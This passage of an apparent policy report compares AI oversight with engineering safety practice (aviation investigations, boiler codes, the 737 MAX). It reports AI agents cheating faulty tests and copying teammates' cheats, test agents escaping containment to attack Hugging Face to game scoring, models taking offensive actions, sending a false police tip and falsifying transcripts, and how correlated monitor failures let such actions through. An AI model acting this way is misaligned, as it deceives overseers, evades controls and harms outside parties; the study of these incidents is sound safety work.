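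Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the models have no publicly known connection. Pairs of more accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. If this pattern holds generally, a more accurate model is a better checker, but its errors are less independent of those made by the model it checks.

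*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the failures came from deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

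Ron and colleagues are nonetheless enthusiastic about voting. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average group of three failed 131. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Voting easily corrects for one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. At least one group in twenty failed 419 tests, the most of any group.

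Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at 224 programming problems and twelve models, most of them well behind today's best. They measured how much of the benefit of independent failures voting actually delivered. For groups of three, the results were:

| How the three programs differed | Share of the possible benefit |
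|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in the same programming language | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 41% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. This suggests that giving the same model new instructions is unlikely to produce an independent reviewer. The programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed. No pair of models did better than the best single model.

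Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that accurate models share more of their errors. The two findings came from different tasks, and a program can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. It is still uncertain whether AI safeguards will become more or less alike as models improve.

Programming mistakes are also only a stand-in for what a safety monitor has to catch. If three AI checks each miss one harmful action in 50 and fail independently, all three will miss the same action one time in 125,000. If half of each check's misses are common to all three, that rises to one in 100. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of this shared fraction, β, for AI safeguards, and even a good average would be too optimistic against anyone looking for the weakness they share.

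### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models in these studies worked separately. When agents can see each other's work, one agent's failure can cause another to fail. Rausand and Lundteigen call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from a common-cause failure.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured such a cascade in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Agents based on one OpenAI model broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% broke it after seeing that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted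 the result, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

If three agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, all three would cheat about once in 3,000 tasks. If one went first and the other two saw its accepted work, all three would cheat about 6% of the time, or roughly 180 times as often. A company that tested these agents one at a time would not detect this increase.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one of these cheats, nearly all of which had been rejected. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat isn't enough once other agents have seen it. That is true of the agents' behaviour, but the reviewer was still useful because, if it caught the later cheats at the same rate, it would have let through fewer than one of the 59 on average. But as more agents cheat, the reviewer has more chances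 to make a mistake.

Good behaviour spread too. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models in a team might therefore slow the spread, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments were also limited, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the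 rule.

### How engineers keep safeguards apart

After the Hugging Face hack OpenAI called for independent controls, and engineers have several ways to get them. Some have a close counterpart in AI:

| What engineers vary | Example | Nearest counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | A reactor can shut down by inserting control rods or by injecting boron | An ordinary program with fixed limits, alongside an AI monitor |
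| Supplier | Two companies built the Airbus A320's main flight-control computers, using different processors | A monitor based on another company's model |
| Team | Separate groups write and check the software | Outside testers who draw up their own list of dangers |
| Power and location | A plant has batteries as well as diesel generators, in different buildings | A monitor on separate machines, with passwords the agent doesn't have |

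Using a different physical principle is probably the most effective method, because it removes the most shared features at once. An elevator's safeties grip the rails by mechanical force, so most things that could break the ropes would not damage the safeties. The program that refuses payments to unapproved accounts has the same advantage over an AI monitor, because it has no training data that could overlap with the agent's, though it can enforce only exact rules. A person is also very different from a model, but may stop paying attention when the AI checks are nearly always right, as Sagan would expect.

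Using a different supplier or team helps less with AI than one might hope. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and the measurements of shared errors suggest that a monitor from another company is better than a second copy of the same model but far from independent. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes even though they were at two universities two thousand miles apart. Separate teams can also share a bad specification. Ron and colleagues traced some joint failures to an ambiguous passage about angles, which adding more programmers would not have fixed. This is why it matters that outside testers write their own list of dangers before they see the developer's.

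Separating power and location has the most straightforward counterpart in AI. When a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, it left only one of thirteen emergency diesel generators usable. Most of the others, or the electrical equipment they needed, were low enough to flood. The usable generator was cooled by air instead of seawater, and it kept two of the six reactors safe. A monitor that runs on the same machines and under the same account as the agent is vulnerable in much the same way as the generators that flooded. Developers know how to separate machines and accounts, and they don't need to understand the model to do it.

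They can also decide what happens when a safeguard fails or disagrees with another. The Gothenburg signals turned red when the programs disagreed, even before anyone had worked out which one was right. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm but didn't stop the training run.

A developer can estimate how independent its safeguards are by giving them the same test cases and counting the ones they all miss. Suppose two monitors each miss 200 of 10,000 harmful actions. If they fail independently, both should miss about 4. If both miss 60, the second monitor catches only 70% of what gets past the first, although it catches 98% of harmful actions on its own. The developer can then examine those 60 cases for whatever the monitors have in common. This method stops working when joint failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical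 Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability aviation demands. AI monitors that miss one harmful action in 50 fail often enough that their developers could measure the overlap now.

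## Can developers learn from small failures before a large one?

Developers can learn from failures that hurt nobody by studying the harmful actions their monitors missed in tests. Aviation does this across a whole industry, through institutions that took decades to build, but the industry has still sometimes ignored clear warnings.

### How aviation collects its lessons

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident. Congress created it in 1967 and separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975. The FAA, which writes and enforces aviation rules, is part of that department, and investigators sometimes have to conclude that the FAA made a mistake.

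The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident, but does not decide who is to blame or who should pay. Federal law also bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less to fear from telling investigators what they did, although a court can still establish the same facts in other ways.

Much of the evidence comes from flight recorders. David Warren, an Australian chemist who had helped study the Comet crashes, proposed recording pilots' voices because investigators had so little other evidence. A modern airliner has one recorder for cockpit sound and another that keeps at least 88 kinds of measurement, such as speed and control positions, from the last 25 hours of flight.

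The NTSB makes recommendations but can't change a rule or ground an aircraft. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer those addressed to it and must give reasons if it refuses. The NTSB publishes the replies and tracks each recommendation until it closes the file. It has made more than 15,000 recommendations, and the recipients have acted on roughly four in five.

Accidents are too rare for aviation to learn everything from them, so it also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

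The FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the report. If the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days, the FAA normally waives any penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, roughly one for every 160 flights that American controllers handle.

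These reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose what to report. They also help only if somebody notices the pattern and acts on it. After the collision near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB found, in data the FAA already had, that airliners and helicopters around the same airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times in a little over three years. In July 2026 the NTSB was still urging Congress to reconcile two competing safety bills (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

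### A cracked fan blade

On 17 April 2018, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380 left New York for Dallas with 149 people on board. About twenty minutes later, a fan blade in the left engine broke off at its root. The blade's impact broke up the engine's outer cover, and a piece of it hit the fuselage and knocked out a window. The passenger beside the window died, and the pilots landed in Philadelphia.

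An electron microscope revealed the fine ridges that a fatigue crack leaves on a broken surface as it grows. Maintenance records showed that mechanics had last overhauled the blade in 2012, 10,712 flights earlier, and had checked it for cracks with fluorescent dye. They had since greased the blades and inspected them by eye seven times. The NTSB concluded that the crack was probably undetectable by either method. It also found that the blade's root had been under more stress than its designers expected.

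The manufacturer had deliberately broken a blade in a test to certify the engine. That test did not reveal the danger because the blade on Flight 1380 struck the casing at a point where more of the force passed into the cover than in the test.

In August 2016, a blade of the same type had already broken on another Southwest 737. Debris made a hole in the fuselage, but everyone survived. The engine's manufacturer then developed an ultrasonic inspection that could find smaller cracks, and in August 2017 the FAA proposed requiring it for some engines. The FAA had still not issued a final rule eight months later, when the blade on Flight 1380 broke.

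Three days after the passenger's death, the FAA gave airlines 20 days to inspect the blades of every such engine with more than 30,000 flights. It soon extended the order to newer blades and required repeat inspections every 3,000 flights, later every 1,600. Redesigning the engine cover has taken much longer. The NTSB recommended it in November 2019, and the FAA proposed a rule in December 2023 that would give airlines until July 2028 to make the change.

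### Damage that came to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the NASA managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had mostly followed the rules. Engineers had first found heat damage on a booster seal after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the engineers studied the damage, decided that the seal could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalization of deviance.

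NASA argued that a seal had worn only a third of the way through, which left a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, objected that the seal was not supposed to wear at all. The wear was evidence that engineers did not understand the joint, so nobody could know that the wear would stop at a third next time.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting because the forecast was so cold. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and the company's own managers overruled their engineers. Much of the discussion concerned flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The pattern is much clearer if the undamaged flights are included. NASA had recovered boosters from 23 earlier flights:

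| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to these seals |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 °C or colder | 4 | 4 |
| About 19 °C or warmer | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20)

or about 1 in 250. Challenger launched at about 2 °C.

Vaughan's idea is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because people who run complicated machines accept small anomalies all the time and most never hurt anyone. NASA repeated the pattern even after the Challenger inquiry. Insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and engineers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven more astronauts died.

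### Fifty-five days at OpenAI

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly known and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

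| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put an internal system out of action. Staff found signs of a serious break-in and took the system offline |
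| 7 July | Tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face reached its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved |

The signs in May came a month before the June alert, which came two weeks before the intrusion peaked. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Covino and colleagues cite media reports that someone had warned the company that its training approach could lead to this kind of incident.

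The decision in June is understandable, because a test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. For the same reason, people running such a test can easily get used to alarms. But the habit Vaughan described formed over years, and OpenAI had only weeks. A simpler explanation may be that no one person had all the information. OpenAI writes that when it dealt with the July break-in, the leaders responsible did not realise how significant the messages between the agents were.

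After that break-in, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within two days, much as the Comets returned to service before anyone knew why one had crashed. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate during a test and who may pause one.

### Six days on site

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long. On the same day, two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked for (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible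 to complete as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

This inquiry differed from an NTSB investigation in several ways:

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The NTSB, under federal law | OpenAI, by invitation |
| What it covers | Whatever may have contributed, including the regulator's decisions | Seven agreed questions about the models' behaviour |
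| Period | As far back as the causes go | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July or later |
| Access | Can issue subpoenas | Data that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Control of the text | The NTSB | OpenAI could remove anything that was not public |
| Proposed remedies | Public recommendations that the regulator must answer | Outside the agreed scope |

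The limits on scope matter most because the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their work therefore doesn't explain why the signs in May and the alert in June led to so little action. An inquiry into Flight 1380 with the same limits would have explained how the blade broke but not why the inspections missed the crack.

They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained that model. METR had asked for much more before the inquiry began. It wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, whereas METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months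 and the NTSB took 19 months to investigate Flight 1380.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* seems at least partly independent, though a reader's comment under it objects that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could cut the text and refuse access next time. METR and Redwood took no fee, saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and published a detailed and unflattering account. They also stated that, apart from the cuts they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The NTSB also depends on engineers from the companies it investigates, because they know the machines best, but those companies can't veto its findings or decide whether it investigates the next accident.

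AI investigators also face problems with their evidence that the NTSB does not. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. The researchers caught their analysis agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some had lied. Agents had also falsified small entries in at least 7% of the transcripts as experiments.

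*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep records of what an agent did, how its system worked and which tools it used, and give those records to investigators on request. The records will be more useful if agents can't write to them.

AI investigators have the advantage of being able to replay an incident with a single detail changed. Anthropic did this after its models attacked real systems during tests in which they had been told they were in a simulation. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Investigators can run such experiments only if the developer lets them use the model.

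### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic had disclosed those attacks on 30 July, after a review of more than 141,000 test runs. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic later searched that many transcripts and traced all four known incidents to tests built by the same partner. Airlines have nothing quite like this ability to search old records for failures that nobody noticed at the time.

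In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

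On 18 July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police complained that the incident took about two months to detect and report.

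The delay lasted 81 days, and for roughly the first ten weeks Anthropic did not know that anything had happened. A stricter deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it by far more.

After the earlier attacks, Anthropic built a monitor that looks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. This is clearly better than an alarm that leaves the test running. But the model that wrote to the police was meant to have internet access, so this kind of monitor might not have stopped it.

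### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

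Covino and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face probably falls below the reporting thresholds of SB 53 and of similar laws in New York and Illinois. They add that these laws require little more than a summary even when they apply.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The breach at Hugging Face seems to fit the code better than it fits SB 53, though it is less clear how the Act applies to a research model that its developer never put on the market.

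Both laws set deadlines that run from when the developer learns of an incident, which would have made little difference in Philadelphia. They also focus on serious harm, so they don't cover most near misses.

The broadest definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published in October. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, does something significant that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The events at OpenAI in May and June would probably have counted under these definitions, as would the visa applications. But the guidance is voluntary. A White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately,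 and Hoefer reports that the task force put an official in charge of designing the process.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining an incident as anything that weakens a claim in the safety case a developer wrote before release, even if no one is hurt. The developer would then have 24 hours to notify the government. If the rule also applied to internal tests, it would have covered the events of 26 May, provided OpenAI had claimed in its safety case that agents could not reach the internet without permission.

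Hoefer points out that a candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. Aviation deals with this by keeping reporters anonymous, waiving penalties and limiting what courts can use. Anonymity will be harder to copy in AI, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of AI companies, and anyone could guess which one had a particular accident. Anonymity could still protect an employee who reports a problem that managers have dismissed.

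### Proposals for an AI investigator

A bipartisan bill in Congress would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill was still a proposal in mid-November, and in early December the United States had no federal body devoted to investigating AI accidents.

The government has tried something similar for cybersecurity. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. Two years later the board published a harsh account of the Microsoft mistakes that let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The board had no power to demand evidence, and in January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. An AI board will need a firmer legal basis if it is to criticise powerful companies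 and the agencies that oversee them.

Most of the other proposals would collect reports without creating an independent investigator. The AI Incident Reporting Act would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran). Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that combines reporting with a power to order shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential reporting channel open to developers and the public, but it would also override the state reporting laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If the federal version then failed in court, the country could be left with weaker rules.

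In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a commission like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and for independent reviewers inside AI companies right away. A commission could recommend a permanent investigator but would not be one itself. Congress has moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one with incident reporting and outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

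### If the first failure is catastrophic

Yudkowsky argues that superhuman AI allows no second try, mainly because no one can investigate a catastrophe that kills everyone. But investigating smaller failures can still help if they come first and people learn enough from them.

Suppose that each time an AI system gets out of control, there is a chance q that the result is a catastrophe. Otherwise the event is a warning, and there is a chance r that people find the underlying cause and remove it. If they don't, the same thing happens again. The process ends in either a catastrophe or a repair, and the chance that it ends in a catastrophe is

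q / (q + (1 − q) × r)

| Chance that an event is catastrophic (q) | If people fix 5% of warnings | If they fix 50% | If they fix all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% | 50% |

Better investigation removes most of the danger when catastrophes are a small share of events, but if they are half of all events, even perfect investigation leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe.

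In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and none was a catastrophe. If those incidents are typical of what goes wrong, then by the rule of three they suggest that q is below about 7% for today's models. But q could rise quickly as models become more capable, and a model that could hide its failures would also give fewer warnings.

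The evidence about r is discouraging. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but its repairs did not prevent the attack. The FAA had 20 months between the first broken blade and the death on Flight 1380, and NASA had seen damaged seals for more than four years before the Challenger disaster. These cases probably make r look too low, because people study the warnings that went unheeded, and there is no disaster to investigate when a repair works.

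A repair also has to address the actual cause of the failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that takes a destructive action. A simple filter that holds such actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that was deliberately working against its developer will find a way around the filter. Developers can only tell which of these happened by investigating.

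NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. OpenAI strengthened its defences before 7 July, but its agents got past them in about a day. A stricter rule would keep a test shut down until someone could explain why the agents broke out.

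## Who writes the technical standards, and who checks them?

A rule that keeps a test shut down until someone can explain an escape won't achieve much if the company running the test also writes the rule, interprets it and decides whether it has complied. In older industries, these jobs mostly belong to different people. Steam boilers are a good example of how this separation came about. The rules for them began as private advice from engineers and insurers and became law almost everywhere in North America.

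### How advice about boilers became law

When the wall of a steam boiler breaks, much of the hot water inside turns to steam at once, and the boiler can fly through several floors. In the 1850s a boiler exploded in the United States almost once every four days, according to Munich Re, which now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, the first American boiler insurer. Many factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two from time to time.

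After the Brockton shoe factory explosion of 1905, Massachusetts appointed a five-man board, which published its boiler rules in 1908, as ASME's *Engineering History* recounts. Other states then wrote their own rules, and manufacturers had to satisfy each state separately. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* reports that one campaigner for uniform laws claimed to have seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it.

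In 1911 ASME set up a committee to write one code for everybody. Its members included two professors, two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer and an insurance engineer. They could build on standards that Hartford had written in 1888 and the manufacturers' association had adopted a year later. The first ASME code came out in 1915 and had 114 small pages.

ASME could not make anyone follow its boiler code. California's legislature had given a state commission the job of writing safety rules for 20 industries, partly because details written into a statute are hard to change. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* describes how the commission consulted unpaid advisers from boiler makers, unions, insurers and users such as Standard Oil. It then printed the whole ASME code in its safety orders, which took effect in January 1917. Western manufacturers had worried that eastern ones would take over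 the market, but in the three years after California adopted the code, the state's largest manufacturer built more boilers than in the ten years before, at 30% lower cost.

California also let insurance companies do much of the checking. If an insurer inspected a boiler, the state did not have to, but the insurer's inspector needed a state certificate and had to report on the state's forms within 21 days. Insurers had good reason to look carefully because they paid when a boiler exploded. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper by Fitch from about 1916, puts the cost of inspection at about half of all premiums. In 1915 inspectors found almost 179,000 defects, about 22,000 of them dangerous.

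In 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector and six colleagues founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that every state would hold inspectors to the same standard. According to the National Board, its founder called it the "enforcement body" of ASME's committee. By the early 2000s, 49 states and every Canadian province had written parts of ASME's code into law, and the code had grown to more than 16,000 pages, according to ASME.

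### How much credit the code deserves

Boilers now kill very few people:

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 |
| Early 1900s | 300 to 400 | 400 to 500 |
| 2000 | no comparable count | 14 |
| 2001 | no comparable count | 12 |

The 1880 figures are Hartford's, from Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Those for the early 1900s are Cook's, and the recent ones come from ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002). The United States had about 50 million people in 1880 and 285 million in 2001, so the death rate fell more than a hundredfold, from about five per million to one per 24 million. The recent figures also include deaths from other pressure vessels, such as air tanks, so the death rate from boilers alone probably fell further. The National Board recorded 2,219 incidents in 2001, but it counts any failure,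 even one without an explosion.

The code explains only part of the improvement, because other things changed over those years too. Steel replaced wrought iron in boiler drums, and in the 1930s manufacturers began to X-ray welded seams and fit reliable flame controls. Factories also switched from steam engines to electric motors. Fitch already expected electricity to cut into the boiler insurance business.

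Earlier evidence from steamboats also suggests caution. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* compares explosions with the distance passengers travelled on America's western rivers. Boilers became steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, before Congress regulated them effectively. An 1838 law made no dramatic difference, but a stricter one in 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first. The study suggests that the federal government may have done more for safety by funding boiler research and publishing the results.

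The evidence for inspection is more direct. In 1920 Hartford's inspectors made 393,900 internal inspections of boilers and judged 1,139 boilers too dangerous to insure, some of which would probably have exploded. By the 1990s the leading causes of incidents were low water, operator error and poor maintenance, according to the National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997). Rules about boiler wall thickness do little to prevent these.

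### A stamp without a calculation

A code also can't make a design safe if nobody checks the design against it. The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, opened in 1980 with walkways hanging across its lobby on steel rods. The fourth-floor walkway was directly above the second-floor one. In the engineers' drawings, each rod ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, with a nut under each walkway to hold it up. The steelwork manufacturer wanted to avoid such long threaded rods, so it proposed hanging the upper walkway from the ceiling and the lower walkway from the upper one.

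The ceiling would carry the same weight either way. But suppose each walkway puts a load P on its nut:

| | Load on the upper nut | Load on the lower nut |
|---|---|---|
| One long rod | P | P |
| Two shorter rods | 2P | P |

With one rod, the walkways are like two people holding the same rope. With two rods, the lower person is holding the upper one's ankles, so the upper person's grip has to support both. Nobody recalculated the connection, and the engineering firm stamped the new drawings. On 17 July 1981, during a dance, the nuts pulled through the upper walkway's beams and both walkways fell, killing 114 people.

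Investigators at the National Bureau of Standards found that even the original connection would have held only about 60% of the load the city's building code required. The change reduced this to about 30%. The steel company had assumed the engineers would check the connection, and the engineers had assumed the steel company would design it properly.

American states license engineers individually, and a licensed engineer who seals a drawing takes personal responsibility for it. In 1986 Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the Kansas City Hyatt Regency walkways, which had collapsed in 1981. The American Society of Civil Engineers later took the position that the structural engineer is responsible for the safety of the whole structure, including connections that someone else details.

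AI has no similar licensing system. The council that writes American engineering exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. A licence would give an AI engineer a reason to refuse to sign off on a model, though it would not tell them how to make it safe.

### Boeing checks Boeing

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Many of the people who had checked the system that caused the crashes worked for Boeing. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

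The system, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. An early design could move the surface 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still used the smaller figure. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives found that some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this and did not report it to the agency.

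*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing told regulators the system's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence. But the tanker's version differed in important ways. In particular, it compared two sensors instead of relying on one. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Its software now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also activates only once each time the readings trigger it, and pilots can always overpower it. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like this one, gave the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees may act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal to pressure those employees.

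Congress kept delegation. The FAA had estimated that it would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual aircraft, on alternate weeks. Delegation can work if the regulator knows enough to choose which parts to check itself, but on the 737 MAX the FAA did not know that it needed to check MCAS.

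### What AI developers promise

AI developers mostly write their own standards. They publish what *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier safety policies. In each policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The developer also describes how it will test for these capabilities and which safeguards it will add if a model crosses a threshold.

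Twelve companies had published policies of this kind by December 2025. The total has meant less since January 2026, when California began to require every large frontier developer to have one. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a similar framework in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. Another 22 Chinese companies have signed more general safety commitments.

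Hartford's standards also began as one company's rules, so these policies could become the first draft of a common code. But Hartford made its rules for other companies' boilers and lost money if they exploded. An AI developer sets the threshold, designs the test, runs it on its own model and judges the result, which is the core of Khlaaf's complaint that AI companies mark their own work.

### What governments require

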